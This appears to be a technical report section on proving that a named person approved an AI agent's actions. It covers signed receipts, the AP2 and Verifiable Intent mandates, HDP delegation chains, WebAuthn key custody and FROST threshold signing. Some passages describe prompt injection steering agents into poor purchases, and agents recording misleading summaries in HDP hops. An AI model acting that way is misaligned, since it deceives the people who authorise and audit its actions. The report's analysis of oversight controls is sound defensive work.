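In the first version, from June 2026, Schrock described a receipt that binds a "named, accountable human approver" to one action. An outsider could supposedly confirm offline that an authorised human had approved it exactly once. By August, the receipt bound only an "enrolled approver key" to the action.

The mechanism for identifying Ana changed less than the wording. Both versions rely on a directory that lists which key is hers, and both warn that whoever controls the directory could register another key under her name. The August wording is more accurate. It states at the start that the link between her identifier and a real person depends on trusting the directory authority. Schrock still referred to a named human in version 06, from early July, and switched to the key in version 07, dated 19 July.

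The June text also said that an approval could be used "at most once, globally". But a receipt is a file that can be copied exactly, so if the company runs two gateways that don't share a list of used approvals, each could accept Ana's approval as new. The August text limits the claim to executors that share such a list, and says that preventing reuse requires an online store. It also adds the audience field, which stops the second gateway from accepting the approval if the gateways have different addresses.

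Version 12, which Schrock dated 16 August, adds a warning about stolen keys. A thief who gets Ana's key in October could sign an approval and backdate it to March, and an auditor couldn't detect this from the signature. The auditor would need independent evidence that the approval existed before the theft.

Schrock's draft has no official standing as a standard. In August, the IETF's page listed it as an individual submission, outside the IETF's formal publication streams. The "Standards Track" label on the title page is only the status Schrock hopes for. Version 12 is the newest in copies of the IETF's records up to 2 September, but Schrock had published thirteen versions since June, so a later one may well exist. Version 12 expires on 17 February 2027.

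### Why a shared key does not convince an outsider

A message authentication code does a similar job to a signature, but uses one secret key instead of a pair of keys. Ana's software uses HMAC, a standard method based on a hash function, to calculate a code *t* = HMAC(*K*, *m*) from her message *m* and the secret key *K*. The gateway has its own copy of *K*, repeats the calculation and accepts the message if it gets the same code.

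This is good evidence for the gateway, which did not make the code itself. But the auditor can't confirm that, because the company could have calculated an identical code the night before her visit. Giving her *K* would let her repeat the calculation, but not tell who did it first. A key pair avoids this problem because the gateway holds only Ana's public key and can't sign with it.

In *aiAuthZ*, Kodathala (2026) built a gateway that uses shared keys. Each user's message has an HMAC code computed over the user, the session, a hash of the message, a random number and the time. The gateway rejects messages that reuse a random number or are older than a set limit, which is 300 seconds by default. Because the gateway stores every user's key, its operator could produce a valid code for any user.

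The code also covers the user's message, not the resulting action. Ana might write "pay the supplier's invoice", and the agent would choose the amount and account. The gateway ties the agent's request to her latest message and checks the request against rules about who may use which tool and with what values, but Ana never signs the payment details.

Kodathala designed aiAuthZ mainly to stop attackers who don't have a key, and the tests suggest it does this well. Fifteen language models faced eight attack scenarios, and those that completed the evaluation refused between 38% and 100% of the attacks on their own. With the aiAuthZ gateway in place, no attack succeeded. On a banking benchmark, it blocked all seven attacker-directed requests but also one legitimate first-time payment. It also issues receipts with HMAC codes and accepted none of 25 forgeries made with the wrong key, but that test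 didn't cover forgeries by a company that has the right key.

*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala et al.) adds the two missing parts: a human step for each action and a receipt signed with a key pair. Schrock bans shared keys from every check an outsider has to make.

### When the facts change but the payment does not

Suppose the bank flags the supplier's account for suspected fraud at 14:03:30, ten seconds after Ana signed. The amount and account are unchanged, so the digest still matches and her signature is valid, but she might not have approved the payment if she had known about the flag.

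A system can tie an approval to the state of the case as well as to the action, as *Loop Engineering* (2026) does for coding agents. If the code changes after a person approves it, the approval lapses, even if the request looks the same on screen.

*Accountable AI Delegation in Banking* (Kurz, Alidemi and Schmidt, 2026) applies a similar rule to payments. Each approval contains the request, the amount, the policy, the system's configuration, an expiry time and a version number for the decision. If important evidence or someone's authority changes, the approval becomes stale and the bank needs a new one. Just before releasing the payment, the bank checks all the conditions again. It then counts the payment against a shared limit, reserves cover for possible losses and writes the record, all in one indivisible step. The bank checks the shared limit separately from the approval's version, so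 other people's payments don't by themselves make Ana's approval stale.

The basic test case is a payment of 60 units. Earlier payments have used 20 of a 100-unit limit, and anything above 50 needs human approval. The bank assesses the payment at time 0 and releases it at time 10. Kurz and colleagues combined eight situations with 18 variations, such as withdrawn authority or expired evidence, to make 144 sequences of events. Their reference program allowed a release in 21 and blocked it in 123.

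Two programs that checked the current state agreed with the reference program every time. A third relied on the state at the end of the assessment and wrongly released payments in 23 of the 123 cases. Kurz and colleagues chose the cases, so this is not an error rate to expect at a real bank.

Another test covered payments that compete for the same limit. Either of two 40-unit payments fits under a limit of 70, but both together exceed it. In 362 of 624 such sequences, a program that reused its whole earlier check made different decisions from the reference program. The programs that rechecked everything matched the reference program in all 624.

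Another of their examples supports keeping the exact policy version in an approval record. In two invented cases, the agent follows the same rule and the bank's transaction records are identical. The bank authorised that rule in one case, but in the other somebody garbled the instructions before they reached the agent. A reviewer can tell the cases apart only if the record also includes the rule the bank authorised.

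All this took place in a simulation with invented inputs. Kurz and colleagues did not test whether an approval was authentic, so their results don't show that the system would catch a forged one. The programs they compared share some code and follow the same specification, so the comparison would not reveal a mistake in the specification. They also ended the simulation when the bank books the payment internally, before any money moves, and assumed that every withdrawal of authority reaches the system without delay. At Ana's company, a fraud warning that reached the gateway at 14:03:42 would be one second too late.

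## Approval given in advance and passed between agents

In every case so far, Ana saw the payment before it was sent. Much of the appeal of agents is that nobody has to check each payment. Early in October, Ana could tell a purchasing agent what it may buy, from whom and for how much, and then go on holiday. When the agent pays three weeks later, she can't have signed that payment, because it didn't exist when she went away.

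The company must now show that Ana signed certain limits and that the payment falls within them. This gives the auditor weaker evidence than her approval of the exact payment would, because it proves only that she approved a range of actions that included this one. The signatures can't show why the agent chose it.

### The two mandates in AP2

In September 2025, Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open protocol for purchases by AI agents. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* separates the shopping agent from the parties that check its purchases: the merchant, the merchant's payment processor and the credential provider (such as a digital wallet), which releases the means of payment. The user approves on a "trusted surface", a screen that no language model controls. One company may play several or all of these roles, in which case it checks its own actions.

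A mandate is a signed statement of what the user lets the agent buy or pay for. The **checkout mandate** covers the goods and goes to the merchant. The **payment mandate** covers the money and goes to the credential provider, the payment processor and sometimes the card network. The merchant signs a description of the finished order, and both mandates then include the hash of that signed description. The hash serves as an action digest, so a thief can't attach a stolen payment mandate to a different order.

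A mandate is closed if it covers one finished order and open if it only sets limits. When the user is present, she sees the final order and signs both closed mandates herself, much as Ana signed the treasury payment. When she is absent, the process is longer:

1. The agent drafts the open mandates, which contain the limits and the agent's own public key.
2. The user approves them on the trusted surface, which signs them.
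3. The user leaves. The agent assembles an order, and the merchant signs it.
4. The agent writes closed mandates for that order and signs them with its own private key. Each includes a hash of the open mandate it relies on.
5. The credential provider checks the payment mandates, and the merchant checks the checkout mandates.

Let *L* be an open mandate, *H*(*L*) its hash and *a* the closed mandate for the final purchase. The verifier accepts *a* only if all three of these hold:

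- The user's signature on *L* is valid.
- The agent's signature on *a* and *H*(*L*) is valid under the public key in *L*.
- Every limit *c* in *L* gives *c*(*a*) = true.

Without the agent's key in *L*, anyone who copied Ana's open mandate could spend under it. If the verifier's software does not recognise one of the limits, it must treat that limit as failed. The merchant or the credential provider can then ask the user to approve the finished order directly.

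The auditor should also ask whose key signed *L*. In one arrangement, the user's own credential signs it, and an outside issuer vouches for that credential. In the other, which AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* calls the "Trusted Agent Provider" model, the company that supplies the agent shows the user the limits and signs with its own key, which it must keep away from the agent. Even then, the mandate is the provider's statement that the user agreed, and a dishonest provider could make the same statement about a user who had seen nothing. The documentation's worked example, a purchase of 199-dollar trainers, uses a key labelled "agent-provider-key-1".

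### Six laptops

Six new employees start at Ana's company on 2 November. She asks the agent to buy each of them a laptop and signs these limits: six laptops of Model A or Model B, from Nordbüro or Bitwerk, for at most 9,000 euros, with payment between 5 and 30 October. The agent might try any of the following purchases.

| Proposed purchase | Result | Who should catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Six Model A from Nordbüro, 9,300 euros, paid 12 October | Refused: too expensive | Credential provider |
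| Six Model B from Laptop Outlet, 7,900 euros, paid 12 October | Refused: seller not on the list | Credential provider and merchant |
| Five Model A from Nordbüro, 7,750 euros, paid 12 October | Refused: wrong quantity | Merchant |
| Six Model A from Bitwerk, 8,400 euros, paid 2 November | Refused: too late | Credential provider |
| Six Model B from Bitwerk, 8,940 euros, paid 28 October, delivered 16 November | Accepted | Nobody |

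The last purchase meets every limit, but the laptops arrive late and six people spend their first two weeks without a computer. Ana's date range applied to the payment, and none of the ten kinds of limit that AP2 defines covers delivery. Developers can add new kinds, each with its own checking rule, but somebody has to anticipate the problem. The limits also don't make the agent choose the cheapest offer. If Nordbüro offers the same laptops for 7,600 euros, the agent can still pay Bitwerk 8,940 euros and pass every check.

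The agent also drafts the limits. Ana may have written "we need these before the new people start", and the agent may have turned that into a payment date. AP2 has the agent repeat back what it thinks it should buy, which gives her a chance to notice a mistake. But the specification doesn't cover how the agent works out the task, so a signed mandate shows which limits Ana accepted, but not whether they matched her request. To check that, the auditor would also need her original message.

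AP2 assumes that nobody can reliably stop prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads, and it treats every language model as a potential attacker. It doesn't claim to prevent bad purchases, but it limits the damage they can do. If an attacker steers Ana's agent towards a poor deal, she could lose up to 9,000 euros on overpriced laptops, but only on the models she listed and from the two sellers she named. These limits probably protect her better than trusting the agent's judgement would, though she could still end up with a purchase she didn't want.

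The check on the goods is less reassuring, because only the merchant has to compare them with Ana's limits before the sale, and the merchant profits if the sale goes through. The credential provider receives the payment mandate, which contains the amount and the seller but not the list of goods. If Bitwerk ignored the check and sold her six tablets, the payment side might not notice. An auditor who later obtained the checkout mandates could still repeat the comparison and find the mismatch.

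### Limits that depend on earlier purchases

A verifier can check a maximum price by looking at one order. AP2 reserves the word "budget" for a running total across several purchases, and checking that total also requires a record of what the agent has already spent. Suppose Ana sets a budget of 9,000 euros for office equipment, and the agent has spent 6,500. A new order for 3,000 should fail because it would bring the total to 9,500. A credential provider that had missed an earlier payment, or had its records reset by an administrator, would let the new order through.

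An agent could also try to use one open mandate twice. It might send Nordbüro and Bitwerk a valid order for 8,900 euros each at the same moment, and each order would be within the limit of 9,000. AP2 forbids the agent to present the mandate again unless it has received a signed rejection of the first attempt. It suggests that ordinary code, not the language model, check each purchase before the agent's key signs it. Credential providers, card networks and payment processors "may" reject overlapping orders, but AP2 doesn't require them to. So the protection depends largely on software run by the agent's supplier, unless the payment side keeps a shared list of used mandates. Schrock's receipts also depended on a shared list.

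The ban on presenting a mandate again also seems to conflict with another part of AP2, which lets the user authorise repeated payments, for example once a month for a year. Presumably a permitted repeat doesn't count as an overlap, but two programmers could read the rules differently.

Software can also misread the unit of a spending limit. AP2 defines the maximum for one payment as a whole number of cents, but one example in its documentation gives 100.50. Another gives 20000, meaning 200 dollars. An example of a running budget uses 1000.00, apparently in dollars. If the screen and the wallet use different units, one cents and the other dollars, Ana's limit is wrong by a factor of a hundred, but her signature on it is still valid.

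### Verifiable Intent's three layers

AP2 lets the agent's supplier sign on the user's behalf. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026), a draft specification at version 0.1, has the user's device sign, and a credential provider vouches for the device's key. The evidence forms a chain in which each layer specifies the key that must sign the next.

| Layer | Signed by | Contents | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
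| 1 | Credential provider | The user's email address, the last four digits of the card, and the device's public key | About a year |
| 2 | The user's device | Either the final order and payment, or limits and the agent's public key | About 15 minutes for a final order; 24 hours to 30 days for limits |
| 3 | The agent | The final payment, for the card network, and the final order, for the merchant | About 5 minutes |

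If the user confirms the final order herself, the chain stops at the second layer. Otherwise the agent signs a third layer in two halves, so that the network doesn't need to see the shopping list and the merchant doesn't need the payment details. Both halves contain the same hash of the order, so an investigator can match them later.

The lifetimes limit how long a thief can use a copied layer. The agent's final signature is valid for about five minutes. A set of limits may last a month, but spending under it also requires the agent's private key. The auditor, who arrives long after everything has expired, needs to know when the agent used each layer, and she can't learn that from an expired credential.

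In Mastercard's specification, software also checks the amount, payee and merchant when the agent pays. The product's name, brand, colour and size only provide context. In one example, a user asks for a tennis racket and some balls for under 300 dollars from a named shop. A price of 310 dollars would fail the check, but a racket in the wrong size could pass if the size appears only in a description.

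The specification does not cover key management, enrolment with the credential provider, dispute resolution or compliance with payment law, among other things. So even when the chain is unbroken, the auditor still has to find out how the device protected its key and whether anyone is obliged to give her the evidence.

### Who now maintains the protocols, and who uses them

Google and Mastercard have handed both protocols to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys. Nishant Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, describes AP2 as the layer that defines and communicates what a user has allowed, and Verifiable Intent as the layer that proves it. The two overlap a good deal, since AP2 already has its own signed mandates and limits. Kaushik worries most that rival protocols will represent consent in incompatible ways, so the alliance may help most by merging the parts that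 overlap.

The alliance's Payments Technical Working Group works on agentic payments. AP2 lists a second group, focused on agent authentication, that will share the work on its specification. Neither protocol has reached version 1.0.

There is little evidence of real use. Google's sample agents for AP2 only simulate the payment providers, and Google expects the protocol to become critical "in the near future", once users hand purchases over to agents entirely. Verifiable Intent looks closer to live payments. Mastercard planned, when it announced the specification, to build it into Agent Pay, its service for purchases by agents, "in the coming months". In a developer guide, Mastercard now tells merchants in Agent Pay to test that they can validate the three-layer chain. This shows that Mastercard expects merchants to receive such chains, but not how many purchases have used one.

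### A token that travels through a chain of agents

AP2 version 0.2 doesn't cover one agent passing a mandate to another, though many companies would handle the laptop purchase that way. Ana gives the task to a treasury agent. The treasury agent has a sourcing agent compare prices, and the sourcing agent has an ordering agent place the order. The ordering agent's only evidence that a person wanted the purchase is the sourcing agent's claim.

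Dalugoda (2026), in *HDP* (Human Delegation Provenance), proposes a token that travels with the task and grows as each agent adds an entry, called a hop. A hop records which agent acted, when, and a short summary of what the agent did or intended to do. The token also records the person, the session, the expiry time and the scope, which includes a plain-language statement such as "buy six laptops for new staff". It may also list permitted tools and the maximum number of hops. Dalugoda's company, Helixar, publishes software for HDP.

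The issuer, the party that creates the token, first signs everything except the hops. If *T* is that content, the root signature is *s*₀ = Sign(*T*). When the *n*th hop *h*ₙ joins the chain, its signature covers the root signature and all the earlier hops with their signatures:

*s*ₙ = Sign(*s*₀, (*h*₁, *s*₁), …, (*h*ₙ₋₁, *s*ₙ₋₁), *h*ₙ)

If someone changes the sourcing agent's entry afterwards, that entry's signature fails, and so does every later one. Before acting, an agent that receives the token should make seven checks:

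1. It supports the token's version of the protocol.
2. The token has not expired. The default lifetime is 24 hours.
3. The root signature is valid.
4. The hops are numbered in order, with no gaps or duplicates.
5. Every hop signature is valid.
6. The chain has no more hops than the token allows.
7. The token belongs to the current session.

An agent can do all this offline with the issuer's public key, the session's identifier and a clock. Dalugoda estimates that checking a chain of ten hops takes less than two milliseconds.

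None of the seven checks compares the action with the scope. If the ordering agent buys sixty laptops instead of six, the token passes. Dalugoda says that HDP records what the person authorised and leaves enforcement to other software. An attacker who has manipulated an agent can also make it record a genuine hop with a misleading summary, which the signatures would preserve.

The chain is also weak at its end, because no later signature covers the last hop. Dalugoda writes that removing a hop makes the signatures fail, which is true of a hop in the middle but not of the last one. Someone could cut off the ordering agent's entry, and the shorter chain would pass all seven checks. An auditor could detect this only with a copy of the full token, perhaps from a supplier that received it.

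She would also have to adapt the checks, which Dalugoda wrote for agents about to act. Six months later, the token has expired and the session is over, so even a genuine token fails the second and seventh checks. She can check the token against the time and session of the purchase instead, but she then needs a reliable source for both.

### The issuer's signature is not Ana's

In version 0.1 of HDP, the issuer's key makes every signature, including those on the hops. Dalugoda acknowledges that a hop signature therefore shows that the issuer recorded a hop, not that the named agent produced it. Similarly, if a server at Ana's company issues the tokens, the root signature proves only that the server signed a claim that she had authorised the purchase. Ana may never have used a key herself. The company could create a token in her name after the purchase, backdate it and add as many hops as it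 liked.

This still helps against outsiders. A malicious web page that tricks the sourcing agent can't produce a valid token, and an action with no token should arouse suspicion. Like Kodathala's shared keys, it helps much less against the company itself. Version 0.2 is meant to give each agent its own key, which would strengthen the hops between agents, but Ana's signature would be at the root only if she acted as the issuer and held the key herself.

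Dalugoda cites the 2025 AI Agent Index, which surveyed 30 agent systems and found only one that signed its requests cryptographically. HDP was an individual submission to the IETF in March 2026, and no working group backed it.

### A receipt the user signs before the agent starts

In the Internet-Draft *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization*, Nelson (2026) tries to reduce this reliance on the company's word. The user signs the original authorisation, called a delegation receipt, with their private key. An append-only log must accept the receipt before the agent starts.

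For the laptops, Ana's receipt would contain:

- lists of allowed and forbidden operations, with the forbidden list taking precedence and no plain-language wording in either;
- prohibitions that the company can't override later, such as a ban on deleting anything;
- a start and end time, which the verifier judges by the log's clock and not by the clock on Ana's computer;
- a hash of the instructions that the company says it will give the agent.

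The logging rule blocks one of the frauds that HDP permits. If the purchase goes wrong on 28 October, the company can't backdate a new receipt to early October, because the log would show when the receipt arrived. This works only if the company doesn't control the log.

The hash of the instructions is meant to expose a company that tells Ana one thing and the agent another. However, the public log establishes only which instructions the company declared. To prove that the agent received different ones, an auditor also has to learn what it received, and the company normally keeps that record. Nelson's claim that anyone could prove the mismatch from the log, without trusting anybody further, therefore seems too strong. An optional field ties the receipt to a measurement from protected hardware, which would reduce this problem if the company used such hardware.

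Nelson also addresses the difficulty of choosing good limits in advance. Before Ana signs, the agent can rehearse the task in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no access to real accounts. The software records everything the agent tries to reach and drafts permissions, and Ana reads a plain-language summary and approves the ones she wants. The rehearsal would show her that buying laptops involves the supplier database and the company card. It would be less likely to reveal that delivery takes three weeks, because permissions describe what an agent may access, not what makes a purchase good.

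When one agent passes work to another, the coordinating agent creates a sub-receipt that refers to Ana's receipt and signs the link with its own key. The sub-receipt can narrow her permissions but not widen them. HDP version 0.1, by contrast, has the issuer sign both the person's authorisation and every hop, and does not check each hop against the authorised scope.

Version 10 of Nelson's text is dated 13 June 2026 and expires on 15 December. It is an individual draft that the IETF has not endorsed. Authproof, the organisation named on it, offers a hosted service that implements the protocol.

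Each receipt includes the public key used to check its signature. The company could therefore generate its own key pair, sign a receipt in early October and log it on time, and the signature would be valid. The auditor still needs separate evidence that the key was Ana's.

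## Who held the key: identity, custody and shared control

Nelson's log could show when a delegation receipt arrived, but the public key in the receipt could have belonged to anyone. The same doubt applies to every signature described so far. The auditor has to find out whether the key was Ana's, who could use it, and whether Ana was entitled to approve a payment of 2.4 million euros at the time. From here on, this report assumes that the treasury payment left on 10 March and the auditor arrives in September.

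### From Ana to her public key

During enrolment, the company links a public key to a person. Someone checks that the woman at the desk is Ana Ruiz, her device generates a key pair, and the device signs a random number to show that it has the private key. The company then records the public key under her name. If the identity check was wrong, every later signature made with that key will be attributed to the wrong person. An attacker who can't steal Ana's key might instead ring the help desk, pose as Ana, report the key lost, and enrol a new one in her name.

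W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026), the WebAuthn standard for security keys and passkeys, gives an example in which an employer posts a worker a security key that is already set up. The employer sends a temporary PIN by another route, so a thief would have to intercept both. But the employer could have used the key before posting it, so the auditor needs evidence that Ana received it and chose a new PIN. Yubico, which makes security keys, plans to add identity checks to its key delivery service, which could give the auditor some evidence from outside Ana's employer.

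The auditor must also be able to check the link herself. Ana might have a certificate, which is a statement that the public key is hers, signed by an outside authority that has checked her identity. Schrock's receipts use a directory that the company maintains. Each entry lists the approver's identifier, public key, custody type, roles and validity dates. Software combines all the entries into one signed value, and each receipt includes a proof that this value covers Ana's entry. When Ana replaces her key, the company ends the old entry and adds a new one.

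Whoever controls the directory could register a false key, so Schrock doesn't want the supplier of the approval software to control it alone. The company should sign the directory with its own key, preferably one kept in hardware. If the company leaves the directory to the supplier, a company administrator or a group of already enrolled approvers must countersign each new entry. When only the supplier has signed the directory, an auditor should treat its entries as the supplier's claims, however well Ana protects her key. The project's own software does not yet apply this last rule.

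These precautions protect the company from its supplier, but they do much less for an auditor who distrusts the company, because its administrator could countersign a false entry. Countersignatures from several other directors are better evidence, since they would all have to join the fraud or be fooled. An outside certificate, or a copy of the directory's signed value that a custodian received in January, is better still. With either, the company can't have invented Ana's entry after the payment went wrong, though it could have enrolled a false key in advance.

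### What she could approve on 10 March

A certificate can show that the key is Ana's without showing how much money she may approve. *Provable Authority* is the company ChainIT's description of its own platform, which keeps identity and authority in separate records. The authority record lists who may act, in what role, for what purpose, within what limits and dates, and whether anyone else must agree. When the board changes a limit, the system adds a new entry linked to the earlier ones, so a reviewer can work out what Ana was allowed to approve on any past day.

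Suppose her record has three versions:

| Version | Date recorded | In force from | Ana's limit in euros |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 January | 2 January | 3,000,000 |
| 2 | 3 March | 3 March | 2,000,000 |
| 3 | 20 April | 20 April | 2,500,000 |

Ana had no authority to approve 2.4 million on 10 March. A payment gateway with an old copy of version 1 would have let the payment through. An auditor in September who looked only at the current limit would also think the payment was fine.

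The record needs to show both when each entry was added and when it took effect. If the company adds an entry on 20 April and dates its effect from 1 March, an auditor should be able to see that the entry was backdated. Linking the entries doesn't by itself stop the company from hiding this, because a company that holds the only copy can rebuild the whole chain. A custodian therefore needs to have received a hash of the record before the dispute.

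*Provable Authority* also distinguishes having authority from being able to use it at a given moment. Ana is still finance director if her identity document has expired or the bank has paused a payment for closer review, but the gateway may refuse her approval until someone resolves the problem. The record of a grant proves what the board granted and when, but the board may have withdrawn it since, so the gateway has to check the grant's current status. In ChainIT's design, the payment's risk determines whether the gateway can use a recent saved copy or must check the live system. The approval record should include the result and time of that check so that the auditor can see which version the gateway relied on.

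Authority can also pass to a deputy. In Schrock's scheme, a deputy can approve an action only if Ana delegated it and could have approved it herself when the deputy signed. If she gives her deputy a limit of three million while her own is two million, the deputy can approve only up to two million. Schrock recommends a delegation chain of at most two links, each with its own signature.

### Who could sign without her

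A WebAuthn signature covers more than the value that a server sends. With *A* for data from the device and *C* for data from the browser, the device calculates:

signature = Sign(*A* ‖ SHA-256(*C*))

The symbol ‖ means that the device joins the two pieces, and SHA-256 is a common hash function. *C* includes the website's address and the challenge, which is the value the server wants signed. *A* includes a counter and several flags, each a single bit:

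- **User present (UP):** someone touched the device or responded to it in a similar way.
- **User verified (UV):** the device accepted a PIN, fingerprint or face.
- **Backup eligible (BE):** the key can be copied to other devices.
- **Backup state (BS):** a backup of the key currently exists.

The newest version of the standard, from August 2026, assigns the two backup flags, according to PPC Land's *WebAuthn Level 3 lets one passkey cover at least five related domains*. The signature covers all four flags, so the company can't change them later without invalidating it.

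Neither of the first two flags identifies Ana. Anyone who touches the device can set UP. Her assistant can set UV by typing her PIN, and the flag doesn't show whether the device checked a PIN or a fingerprint. Schrock requires UV for the strongest class of approval, so finding the device on her desk is not enough to give that approval.

The flags are also only as reliable as the device. The WebAuthn standard allows software-only authenticators, and a dishonest one could set UV without checking anything. Attestation helps because, when Ana enrols, her device can present a statement, backed by the manufacturer's key, that shows which model it is. Some company security keys can also identify the individual device. Yubico (2026) says that a YubiKey with firmware version 5.8, released in July, can do this for up to 16 sites. If the company also has Ana's receipt for that device, the auditor can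 connect the signature to a device she was given.

How strong the evidence is depends largely on who could have signed without her:

| Where the key is | Who could sign without Ana | What the auditor should request |
|---|---|---|
| In ordinary software on her laptop | Malware, a laptop administrator, or anyone with a copy | Evidence of who had access to the laptop and its backups |
| In a security key that needs a touch and a PIN | Someone with the device and the PIN | Attestation from enrolment, and the UV flag |
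| In a passkey synchronised through a cloud account | Someone who takes over the account or can unlock another of her devices | The backup flags, and the account's recovery and device history |
| With an outside signing service | Someone who can authenticate as Ana, or insiders who defeat the service's controls | The service's audit reports, and its record of this signature |

Copying a software key may leave no trace, so the company can rarely show that nobody copied it. Schrock accepts software keys where WebAuthn is impractical, but requires receipts to note the lower assurance. Synchronised passkeys are convenient because Ana can lose her phone without losing her key. Cloud providers commonly encrypt these passkeys so that even the provider can't read them, but an attacker who gets through account recovery may be able to add a device. In the W3C's examples, consumers use synchronised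 passkeys and employees use keys that stay on one device. Single-device keys seem right for large payments too, and a gateway can require them by refusing any key whose BE (backup eligible) flag is set.

If Ana uses a signing service, she never has the key. The EU's eIDAS regulation requires an advanced electronic signature to use a key that the signer can control alone "with a high level of confidence". A provider can meet this "sole control" requirement while keeping the key in its own protected hardware, as long as only Ana can cause the key to be used. The European standard EN 419241-1 defines two levels of sole control. At the lower level, the service's software checks Ana's login and then has the hardware sign. At the higher level, a protected module checks an authorisation that covers Ana, her key and the hash of the exact document, so an employee of the service can't reuse that authorisation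 for another payment.

The auditor should still ask who runs the login. If the service relies on the company's login system, a company administrator might be able to reset Ana's access and sign as her. The problem is more obvious in Schrock's weakest class, where the supplier of the approval software holds Ana's key and signs after she logs in. Schrock says auditors should treat the result as the supplier's assertion, and that new systems should not work this way.

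### What a tap on a YubiKey proves

In March 2026, IBM, Auth0 and Yubico presented a joint scheme for approving the actions of AI agents. According to IT Brief New Zealand, IBM supplies the agents, Auth0 handles the approval requests and the YubiKey provides the physical check. When an agent proposes a risky action, the approver receives a message such as "Approve $500,000 transfer to Vendor X" and confirms by tapping her YubiKey. Kaul, a partner at IBM Consulting who co-wrote the account of the scheme on Yubico's website, says this provides non-repudiation.

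Whether the signature links Ana's tap to the payment depends on what the YubiKey signs, which Kaul doesn't specify. In an ordinary WebAuthn login, the challenge is a random number. If Kaul's scheme does the same, the signature shows that Ana's key responded to the login request but contains nothing about the payment, and the company could later claim that the tap was for a different one. Schrock avoids this by using the hash of the authorisation context as the challenge, so the signature covers the amount and account.

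Auth0's *User Authorization with CIBA* describes how to use CIBA, a standard for asking a user to approve something on a separate device. Software acting for the agent sends the payment details to Auth0, which passes them to Ana's phone. She accepts or declines, and if she accepts, Auth0 issues an access token that contains the details. Every request needs a new answer, so an old approval can't cover a new payment. But the documented steps don't include Ana signing the details, so the token is Auth0's statement that she agreed. That is better evidence than the company's own log, but the auditor must still trust Auth0 and the way the company set up Ana's account.

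Yubico (2026) announced another scheme that month with Delinea, which manages access to computer systems. According to Scoop, the approver uses a YubiKey to sign an envelope containing a "role delegation token" before the work continues. This sounds closer to what the auditor needs, provided the envelope includes the exact action and not only a role or general permission.

Yubico's *Signing Extension Preview* describes an experimental feature of the YubiKey 5.8 firmware that makes it easier to sign an action directly. The device signs exactly the data it receives, without adding the usual WebAuthn data, and requires a touch for each signature. An auditor could check the result with ordinary software. Biometric Update's *YubiKey 5.8 brings hardware-backed authorization to passkeys* adds that the signing key is separate from the login key, which reduces the risk of confusing a login with an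 approval. Yubico warns developers not to use the feature in production yet.

The feature also has two drawbacks for an auditor. Without the usual WebAuthn data, the signature no longer covers the UP and UV flags, so the auditor has to find out from other records whether the device required a PIN. And one YubiKey can have any number of signing keys that outsiders can't link to each other. This protects people's privacy across services, but it means the company must record each new key under Ana's name before she uses it.

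A signature over the action digest would show only that someone touched the YubiKey and that it signed that action. Tech Times' *YubiKey 5.8 Ships Hardware-Backed Authorization for AI Agent Workflows* goes further, claiming that a touch proves "a human consciously authorized that specific action". But a YubiKey has no screen, so Ana depends on her computer or phone to show her what she is signing.

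### Splitting a key between three people

A company may not want any one person to be able to use an important key. Secret sharing divides the key into parts, called shares, so that a chosen number of people can reconstruct it but fewer learn nothing. Take a 2-of-3 example in which the key is the number 5. All calculations keep only the remainder after division by 17, so 18 becomes 1 and −8 becomes 9. The company picks a random number, here 9, and calculates *f*(*x*) = 5 + 9*x*:

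- Ana's share is *f*(1) = 14.
- Ben's share is *f*(2) = 23, which becomes 6.
- Clara's share is *f*(3) = 32, which becomes 15.

The shares lie on a straight line, and any two of them are enough to find the key at *f*(0). With Ana's share of 14 and Ben's share of 6, the key is 2 × 14 − 6 = 22, which is 5 modulo 17. Ana learns nothing about the key from her share alone, because every possible key has exactly one random number that would have given her 14. Unlike the key in this example, a real key is far too large to guess.

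The weakness is that, to sign, Ana and Ben have to combine their shares on one computer, which then has the whole key and could sign again without them.

Threshold signing avoids this by having each person calculate part of the signature. Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, in *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures*, specify one such method. Its main idea works with the same small numbers. In a Schnorr signature, the signer calculates *z* = *r* + *c* × *key*, where *r* is a secret random number and *c* comes from hashing the message together with other public values. Let *c* be 3, and let Ana and Ben choose the random numbers 4 and 10:

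- Ana calculates 4 + 3 × (2 × 14) = 88, which becomes 3.
- Ben calculates 10 + 3 × (−6) = −8, which becomes 9.
- Together they get 3 + 9 = 12.

Someone with the whole key, 5, would have calculated 14 + 3 × 5 = 29, which also becomes 12. But neither Ana nor Ben ever computed that key, and their random numbers hid their shares from whoever added the two results.

In the first round of FROST, the signers exchange public values that fix their random numbers. In the second, each calculates a part of the signature. Each signer uses two random numbers instead of one, to block attacks that combine several signing sessions, and must choose new ones for every signature, because reusing them could reveal the signer's share. IRTF's *Two-Round Threshold Schnorr Signatures with FROST* (2022), an earlier draft, notes that the signatures are compatible with RFC 8032, a common signature standard, so the auditor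 may not need special software. The company also has to create the shares safely. If one computer generates the key and hands out the shares, it briefly has the whole key. The members can avoid this by generating their shares jointly.

The *FROST Interactive Explainer* notes that the finished signature is indistinguishable from a regular Schnorr signature. This is a serious drawback for the auditor. She learns that the holders of two shares took part, but not whether they were Ana and Ben, Ana and Clara, or Ben and Clara, so Ana can say that it was the other two. A log might show who took part, but if the company wrote it, the auditor has to trust the company.

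Separate signatures are better for proving that a *named* person approved. In Schrock's scheme for several approvers, each signs their own copy of the authorisation context, and the receipt identifies everyone who signed. It also lists the eligible approvers whose signatures the company didn't need. The drawback is that anyone who sees the receipt learns their identifiers, although some signature schemes can hide the signer until a challenge.

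Threshold signing can still protect Ana's own key. The company could split the key between her phone and a server so that signing requires both. Neither a thief with only the phone nor an administrator with only the server could sign, and the public key would still be Ana's alone.

### Signing keys and keys that open records

The company also needs keys to decrypt stored approval records. These should never be the same as Ana's signing key, because losing them has different consequences:

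| What happens | Ana's signing key | A key that opens records |
|---|---|---|
| Someone destroys it | Ana enrols a new key, and her old signatures remain valid | Nobody can read the records |
| Someone copies it | The thief can forge approvals | The thief can read the records but not forge her signature |
| Sensible backup | None | Shares held by several parties |

A backup of Ana's signing key would weaken the evidence, since she could say that whoever held the backup had signed. If the record key had no backup, the company could claim to have lost the key to an inconvenient record. The commitment would survive, but the auditor would have no record to check against it.

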